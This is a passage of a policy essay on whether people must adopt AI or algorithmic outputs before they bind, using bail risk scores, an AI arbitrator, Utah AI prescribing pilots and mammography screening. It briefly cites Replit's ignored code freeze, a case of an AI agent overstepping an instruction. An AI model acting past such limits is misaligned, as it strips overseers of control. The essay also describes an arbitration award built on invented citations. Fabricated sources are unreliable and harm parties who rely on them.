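Kentucky went further with a 2011 law that required judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions and favoured release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examined more than a million criminal cases from the state. Judges changed how they set bail considerably, but the share of defendants they released rose only a little, and the changes faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed hearings and crime before trial both increased. After allowing for regional trends, Stevenson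 found that the scores had no effect on racial disparities in detention. The same law reformed drug sentencing, which makes the effect of the scores harder to isolate.

This is almost the reverse of what happened in the Polish job centres, where clerks hardly ever changed the software's category. Judges expect to use their own discretion and don't have to explain disagreements to a supervisor. A legislature can require judges to look at a score, and software could prevent a bail order from being recorded until the judge had opened the score, but Kentucky's experience suggests that neither would give the score much lasting influence.

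Whether judges should follow the scores more often depends on how good their reasons for overriding them are. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so they relied on the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random. Some judges release more people than others, so the behavior of defendants whom lenient judges release indicates how those whom strict judges detain would have behaved. This let the researchers compare each judge's overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved.

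About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 percent did better in accuracy and fairness. These judges appeared to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events.

The study measures success by whether released defendants commit pretrial misconduct. A judge might release someone with a high risk score because she is ill or has a newborn, accepting a higher risk for a reason the measure doesn't capture. But such reasons would have to explain a great many overrides.

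A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced different results. It covered about 1,900 cases and tested the effect of giving the judge the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used set of risk scores with a bail recommendation. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour, with weak evidence that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. In a later analysis, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found that the recommendation did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and that following the score alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's.

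The two results can both be true, because the courts, formulas and comparisons differed. Angelova and colleagues examined the cases in which judges overrode an algorithm, while the Wisconsin researchers compared whole sets of decisions. Taken together, the results rule out any general claim that letting judges refuse a score improves or worsens outcomes. A court that wants to know whether its own judges' overrides help has to store the score, the recommendation, the order and what happened next. Even then, one judge's overrides may be too few for a reliable estimate. The court also could hardly take discretion away from the judges who use it badly without a change in the law.

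### An arbitrator that drafts the award

Arbitration is a private alternative to court. The parties agree in advance to accept an arbitrator's decision, called an award, and a court will normally enforce it. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider, launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the developers trained it on past AAA construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples.

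The process alternates between software and people. The parties submit their arguments and evidence, the AI summarises them, and the parties check and comment on the summaries. The AI then sets out the key issues, which a human arbitrator reviews and edits. It analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give it feedback. Finally, it drafts an award with brief reasons, any damages and a division of costs. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft and must sign the award before the online platform announces it to the parties.

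The parties never see the draft, so it can't reach them by mistake as the drafts in New Jersey and Mississippi did. But the rules don't specify how thorough the review has to be, or require the arbitrator to record a view of the case before seeing the AI's analysis. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The $2,500 filing fee has to cover both the association's costs and the arbitrator's pay. At an assumed $400 an hour, the whole fee would pay for just over six hours of the arbitrator's time, which may be enough for a small dispute with few documents.

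The AI also chooses the human arbitrator from the association's list. Nothing suggests that it favours people who approve its drafts, but a random draw among qualified arbitrators would rule this out. Parties who use the rules also agree never to call the arbitrator to testify, so they can't ask how the arbitrator reviewed the draft. The Supreme Court gave American officials similar protection in the *Morgan* litigation.

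The American Arbitration Association describes its AI's role in two ways. On its *AI Arbitrator* page, it says the tool "does not make case decisions on its own". Under its rules, the parties consent to have the AI "make a preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator reviews and finalises. An earlier version of that rule had the human "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" the decision, and the association later added "revising as needed". The association also offers the same technology as a Resolution Simulator, which gives a non-binding prediction from one party's documents before a case begins.

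The wording may matter in California, where a law signed on 30 September 2026 forbids an arbitrator to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574*, 2026). It will probably take effect in January. Reed Smith (2026), a law firm, wrote that an earlier version would rule out the AI arbitrator for arbitrations based in California. A "preliminary decision" sounds very much like part of the process, though the association could answer that a draft is not a decision. The new section sets no penalty of its own, and it may conflict with federal arbitration law. David Horton, a law professor, raised that possibility about a categorical state ban on AI in arbitration in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

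Little evidence has appeared since the launch. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not issued its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association claims that cases finish 20 to 25 percent faster and cost at least 35 percent less, but it had already published those figures in October 2025, in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, and attributed them to early testing. It also told Bloomberg that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a larger saving. None of these figures measures how often human arbitrators change the drafts, which would be more useful for judging their review.

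### Written reasons as evidence

Courts and arbitrators usually have to explain their decisions. Reasons let the losing side see what to appeal. They have also served as evidence that somebody thought about the case, because they are hard to write without doing so. Judges sometimes say an opinion "won't write" when they have settled on an outcome, tried to justify it, and found that the argument doesn't work. A model can produce a fluent argument for either side, so a judge who starts from its draft may never discover such a problem.

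Some invented numbers show how much evidence this costs. Let J mean that a judge has properly considered a case and R that the order contains good reasons. By Bayes' rule,

P(J | R) = P(R | J) P(J) / [P(R | J) P(J) + P(R | not J) P(not J)]

Suppose judges properly consider 80 percent of cases and give good reasons in 95 percent of those. If they give good reasons in only 10 percent of the cases they haven't properly considered, a reader who sees good reasons can be 97 percent confident that the judge considered the case. If a model raises that 10 percent to 90 percent, the reader's confidence falls to 81 percent, barely above the 80 percent it would be without reading the reasons.

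Judges relied on other people's drafts long before AI, so their written opinions were never perfect evidence of their own thinking. But a law clerk who drafts an opinion has to work through the case, and can tell the judge if the planned outcome can't be justified. When a model writes the draft and the judge signs it unread, nobody may have worked through the case.

So far, the clearest sign of an unread draft has been a mistake that a careful reader would have caught. In August 2025 an arbitrator dismissed a claim in a dispute over about 1.2 million Canadian dollars between a Quebec care provider and the public health authority. According to Gowling WLG, the award cited three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award that do not exist, along with a real tribunal decision that did not support the point. Quebec's Superior Court set the award aside in April 2026. Wolters Kluwer's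 *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* reports that the court found the parties were entitled to a decision by the arbitrator they had chosen. The court reasoned that the invented sources were central to the award and that, by relying on them unchecked, the arbitrator had in effect delegated the decision. It added that wrong citations or AI assistance do not always require an award to be set aside.

The court inferred from the errors what the arbitrator had done. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI in a decision without such errors. Verification rules make detection harder, because if a clerk or a program checks every citation, as is now widely recommended, the false ones disappear and an unread draft looks the same as a carefully considered decision.

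American courts would have trouble correcting even obvious errors in an arbitration award. Federal law lets them set an award aside only on narrow grounds, such as bias or an arbitrator exceeding the powers the parties gave, and they generally can't examine the reasoning. Horton doubted that an invented citation would be enough to set one aside. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case. A federal court in California dismissed his petition for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025, without deciding whether such use would justify setting the award aside.

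Reasons remain useful whoever writes them, because the parties can still check them against the evidence and the law. But a model's draft doesn't show that the judge or arbitrator thought about the case, so a court needs other evidence of that. At an oral hearing, the judge's questions show what the judge has understood. In a case decided on documents, the platform could ask for the arbitrator's own answer before showing the draft, as the benefits office could with its caseworkers, and for the two or three exhibits that matter most. An arbitrator could still get the answer from another chatbot, but that would take deliberate extra effort.

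## The case for structural enforcement and the objections to it

The argument for enforcing the adoption rule in software has four premises:

1. Some outcomes should bind people only if an accountable person has adopted them.
2. Policy alone does not achieve this when staff have many cases and little time.
3. Software can secure the observable part of the rule, namely that an authorised person adopted this exact outcome before it took effect.
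4. The cost of doing so is acceptable.

Software should enforce the rule for any type of decision where all four conditions hold. Each type needs its own assessment, because enforcement may be too burdensome for acne prescriptions but could still be justified for benefit recoveries.

### Outcomes that may not need a person

Supporters of human adoption usually argue that an affected person should be able to hold someone accountable, and that a human decider can consider circumstances missing from the model's input. One objection is that some outcomes improve, or reach people sooner, with less human adoption.

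In October 2026 Utah let Nolla Health begin a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments from a short list of creams and gels. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The adoption rule therefore holds only for the first 100 patients, because after that a pharmacy can fill a prescription that no physician has approved.

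If the physicians find no wrong prescription among 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent (at 95 percent confidence). After 500 patients without an error, that upper limit falls to 0.6 percent. An error rate of 0.6 percent may be acceptable for a cream that a patient can stop using, but it would not be for an opioid.

Under the pilot, a company can also be held accountable for a prescription that no physician adopted. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months from the launch and states that it is not an endorsement. Patients who suffer physical harm can still sue the company under any law that the agreement does not waive. But a lawsuit compensates a patient only after the harm, which an attentive physician might have prevented.

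An earlier Utah pilot was more controversial. Since January 2026, a system from the company Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers then sample about 10 percent. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April the state's medical licensing board sent a letter strongly recommending that the pilot be suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed it. Less than six months later, the state also approved Nolla's pilot. Renewals are a harder case than acne creams. A patient who can't get an appointment may run out of medicine, but a renewal also gives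 a doctor a chance to notice that the medicine no longer suits the patient.

The best evidence that less human work can produce better results comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each scan for risk, sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that using AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent (ecancer, 2026).

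The AI in this trial decided whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and the radiologists decided whether the woman needed further tests. The trial therefore supports removing the second reader from low-risk scans, but it did not test removing both. Still, when the software assigned a single reader, that choice took effect without anyone approving it for that woman, and nobody else checked the scan for a cancer that reader had missed. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, a difference that was not statistically significant but gives no sign that the arrangement harmed women.

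In *The Last Human Gate*, Canale (2026) goes further and proposes letting software replace human reviewers in the checks that companies make before they buy or launch a computer system, such as whether a contract protects personal data. Canale sets three conditions: the software must have access to the facts that the policy requires, its reviews must meet the required standard, and it must have valid authority for whatever it commits the company to.

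Canale tested three AI models on 300 invented projects, each of which had to pass five or six reviews. A review succeeded only if the decision, the findings, the required actions, the evidence and the authorisation were all correct.

| Reviewer | Successful reviews | Projects with every review successful |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.0% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 74.2% | 24.7% |
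| Fixed rules, no AI model | 100% | 100% |

Most of the failures concerned how the models quoted evidence. Gemini made the correct decision in every review, and the other two models wrongly approved one project each. The fixed rules' perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the rules received the facts in structured form and the program that defined the policy also defined the right answers. Still, the result suggests that a company doesn't need a person or an AI model to apply its policy if it can write the policy as exact rules and supply the facts.

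Even Canale's proposal, which would replace the human reviewer, keeps a structural check on authority. Reviewers could ask to approve a project conditionally, and separate software checked whether the company had given them the power to do so. Gemini, the most accurate model, made 864 such requests, and the software refused 466 of them.

A human adopter can look for information that the documents under review lack. In one of Canale's examples, two projects had identical text in all 26 of their Word documents but required different decisions, because a separate data file gave a different status for the supplier's background checks. No reviewer, human or AI, who saw only the documents could have decided both correctly. The caseworker in the benefits office has the same problem with a wage entry that might be back pay, which is why her phone call to the employer matters.

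*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* argues that confining AI to advice leads to an impasse, because people remain the bottleneck and the organisation gets only part of the benefit. But the book would let software act alone only if somebody could undo the action, with a target of less than five minutes, and it sends irreversible actions to a person. This rule works better for restarting a server, where a failure usually shows at once, than for benefit payments. The payment system could return a wrongly deducted 115 euros in seconds, but only after someone had noticed the error, which might take months.

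Despite these objections, the premise still holds for a narrower class of outcomes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) proposes a way to identify that class. Governments may leave a decision mainly or wholly to an algorithm if it requires little discretion and tests have shown the algorithm to be trustworthy relative to what is at stake. If the decision requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In cases between these two, people should mostly decide, and use the algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit. A choice among a few acne creams may belong in the first group, but recovering money does not when the decision depends on whether repayment would cause hardship.

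### The defence of policy

Managers can change a written instruction in an afternoon, while a change to a database may take months. Staff who understand the purpose of a rule can also recognise an exception that nobody foresaw. Green draws on the political scientist Michael Lipsky's work on "street-level bureaucrats", such as judges, police officers, teachers and social workers, who apply public policy to individuals. They have to treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's circumstances, and there is no formula for balancing the two. Software that blocks certain steps can shift the balance towards uniformity, which sometimes harms people, as when four patients in the hard-stop trial went without treatment they needed.

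This defence is strongest against software that prescribes how to judge a case, which the adoption rule does not do. A caseworker who thinks a recovery would be cruel can reject, reduce or postpone it. The software only blocks recoveries she has not signed. This check limits programmers and managers who might otherwise leave her out of the decision, so it can protect professional judgement as well as restrict it.

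Policy is also weak against software faults, which have little to do with how conscientious the staff are. If the benefits office handles 200,000 recoveries a year and its staff forget the adoption step once in a thousand cases, there will be 200 unadopted recoveries, spread over the year. But if a programmer connects the payment system to the wrong table, every proposal from that night may go out, and the same will happen the next night. Staff training has no effect on a batch job, and an auditor who samples files each quarter may find the fault only after thousands of deductions.

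The premise's point about workload and time pressure, however, supports structural enforcement less than it first appears to. A caseworker with three hundred files an hour will probably click "adopt" without reading them, and no database constraint can prevent that. The remedy is fewer cases or more staff, which is a decision for managers.

The evidence against policy is also selective. Replit's ignored code freeze and Judge Neals's unwritten ban on AI became known because they failed, while offices where staff follow the rule don't make the news. In a team of five that handles forty unusual cases a month, the manager can read every file, and a database constraint may add little. If senior managers want outcomes that no decision-maker has adopted, as they did in Robodebt, neither policy nor software they control will stop them.

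### What a guaranteed signature is worth

Software can reliably establish that somebody signed. Ben Green and Madeleine Clare Elish give reasons to fear that this makes matters worse.

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. All of them depend on people being able to correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green argues that most research contradicts this by showing that people follow bad advice and override good advice. Requiring human oversight nevertheless reassures the public, so agencies adopt algorithms that would otherwise face more resistance. Austria's employment service, for example, promoted its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics raised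 concerns, the service described the output as only a "second opinion" for staff to review.

If people object to police facial recognition because it expands surveillance, better reviewers who correct its errors would not address that objection. Green expects that effective review would also make it harder to argue that the police should not use the system at all.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares a human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a *moral crumple zone* protects the technology and the organisation behind it by leaving the operator to take the blame. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, news reports blamed human error. The operators had shut off pumps that should have stayed on, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the indirect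 reading they relied on was wrong. The plant's managers had also ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters.

One of Elish's examples closely resembles an adoption step. In 2015 Tesla proposed that before a car in autonomous mode changed lanes, the driver would have to "sign off" by using the turn signal. The driver would then have approved the manoeuvre, even though the car had selected it and the driver might have had only a moment to check it.

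Structural enforcement could strengthen both effects. If a recovery turns out to be wrong and nobody signed it, the office has to defend its software, but it can blame the caseworker if the database holds her name, the time, the exact amount and proof that she opened the payroll file. The record does not show that a manager gave her three hundred files that hour. In a case Green describes, facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man. The police chief said that the technology had not failed and blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had acknowledged that the system misidentified people 96 percent of the time.

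Records can also move blame upwards, though. The figure of 1.2 seconds per denial at Cigna came from the company's own documents, and it embarrassed the company more than any individual doctor. Elish describes how operators escaped blame in the 1980s, when a software fault caused the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not have known, because the machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose. By the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had spent months on them and had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

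The Therac-25 case suggests that an adoption record should contain more than a signature. The benefits office could also store what the screen showed, which facts were missing, how many cases the caseworker had that day and whether she had raised an objection. An investigator could then see what she could have known. The office might prefer not to collect evidence against itself, so a law or a regulator may have to require it, and claimants' lawyers need access to it.

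Green would not consider better records sufficient. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that any human review it plans works, and then obtain approval through a public process. This proposal is compatible with structural enforcement and would make agencies more honest about how well their review works. An agency would have to publish how many planted errors its reviewers catch, and if they caught few, it could not justify using the system by adding a signature.

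His argument has gaps too. He supports the claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems with examples, not measurements, so nobody knows how often agencies would have abandoned an algorithm without such a rule. He also acknowledges that hotline workers in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores. But he is right that guaranteeing a signature does not ensure protection. Defenders of structural enforcement should claim only that it prevents outcomes nobody signed, and they have to show separately that the reviewers do some good.

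### Rigidity, delay and the power to configure

In *Never the Number*, Wu (2026) holds that a component that can fabricate may influence which action somebody proposes, but never which action the system executes. The design comes from software that answered business questions from a company's database. A language model helps the user formulate a question, the user confirms it in ordinary language, and fixed code computes the answer. Wu is unusually open about the drawback of such a strict boundary, which is that the system declines any question that does not fit a form the code can handle.

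A language model in such a system cannot invent a sales figure, but users cannot get answers to questions the designers left out. Wu reports that a system of this kind ran for two years but gives no figures on accuracy or use, so readers can't tell how many reasonable questions it rejected. The benefits office would have the same problem if a caseworker wanted to recover 920 euros now and the rest only if the claimant found a job, because the decision table would have nowhere to put the condition. She might choose the closest available option, and the database would then record a decision that differed from hers.

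Delay is easier to see, since every outcome that needs a signature waits for someone to give it. But an organisation can easily overestimate the time it would save by dropping the requirement, because the cases left for people tend to be the difficult ones. Canale gives an example in which software handles 80 percent of cases. If the remaining 20 percent take twice as long as the average case, they account for 40 percent of the original work. If they then take 50 percent longer, perhaps because staff have to reconstruct what the software did, they account for 60 percent. In a larger calculation with 140 full-time staff, Canale keeps the share of automated cases fixed and varies only the effort that remains. The organisation then needs anywhere from 44 to 169 people. The figures are invented, but they show that automating most reviews can increase the total work.

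Structural enforcement also gives power to whoever configures it. An engineer who writes the adoption check decides which job grades count as authorised, what the reviewer sees and which cases skip review. Staff can't argue with an error message as they could with a manager's instruction. In Utah, an agreement between Doctronic and the state set the terms on which the company's software may renew prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), whose members know most about prescribing, complained that it had learned of the agreement late.

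A supplier can hold this power too. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* points out that an officer may formally decide while an AI company determines the options by updating the model, restricting its use or threatening to withdraw it. The paper argues for building human authority into the system so that it does not depend on "trusting the operator to behave cautiously under pressure". It proposes that the armed forces treat commercial models as replaceable parts and keep control of the rules, the logs and the final authorisation. This would reduce the supplier's power but concentrate power in whichever military office controls the rules.

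*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* gives a partial answer. One employee writes the rules that limit the software, two others must sign them, and whoever audits the rules in an area may not write rules for that area. The benefits office could use the same arrangement for changes to its adoption check and publish each change so that caseworkers and claimants' groups could object.

Both camps, Wu and the military paper on one side and Canale and the architecture book on the other, support putting fixed software between a model and any consequential action. They disagree about whether a person must approve each case or only the rules. None of the four works settles the question with field data. The military paper and the architecture book are conceptual, Canale used synthetic projects, and Wu leaves out the measurements.

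### When each position is strongest

Earlier arithmetic compared the errors that reviewers remove with the errors they add. To decide whether adoption is worth requiring, an organisation also has to count harm and cost. As before, let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that reviewers catch, and r the share of correct ones that they reject. Let H be the harm when a wrong outcome takes effect, D the harm when a reviewer rejects a correct one, and K the cost of reviewing a case. Adoption is worth its cost if

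c × e × H > r × (1 − e) × D + K

Suppose a review takes ten minutes and costs the benefits office 5 euros. Suppose also that reviewers reject 1 percent of correct proposals, and that wrongly rejecting a valid recovery costs the office 50 euros in extra work.

| Wrong recommendations | Errors that reviewers catch | Harm per wrong outcome at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | about 183 euros |
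| 5% | 15% | 730 euros |
| 0.1% | 60% | about 9,200 euros |

A low error rate is therefore the best argument for letting outputs bind without adoption, provided that somebody has measured it on cases like the ones at hand, because an overall average can mislead. If the model is wrong in 0.1 percent of all recoveries but in 20 percent of those that involve back pay, the office should require adoption for the back-pay cases and may not need it for the rest.

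Reversibility lowers H only if someone notices the error. A patient can see that a cream irritates her skin and stop using it, but a claimant may not know that a deduction is wrong, and a refund may come too late, as it did for some people in Michigan. The case for having a person approve decisions in advance is strongest where errors take a long time to notice or cannot be repaired.

High volume both strengthens and weakens the case for structural enforcement. An office that handles 200,000 cases can spread the cost of building a reliable check over all of them, and it has more to lose from a single bypass. But high volume also exhausts reviewers, which reduces c. If c falls close to zero, the office pays for signatures that protect almost nobody. It can then hire more staff, send fewer cases to people, or seek legal authority to make the outputs binding without human review. The case for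 relying on policy and training is strongest at low volume, where cases vary and colleagues know each other's work.

The formula counts a euro of loss the same no matter who bears it. In the benefits office, the claimant suffers H and the office pays K, so an office that looks only at its own budget will require too little review. An insurer that lets software approve treatments mostly bears the cost of mistakes itself. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that debates about oversight centre on the professional who uses the system and should also cover whether the person subject to the decision can understand and question it. An acne patient chose the service, would bear the harm of both a delay and a mistake, and can see a doctor instead. The claimant did not choose the model and can't go to another benefits office, so the argument for requiring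 a human to decide first is much stronger for her, even if the two systems make mistakes equally often.
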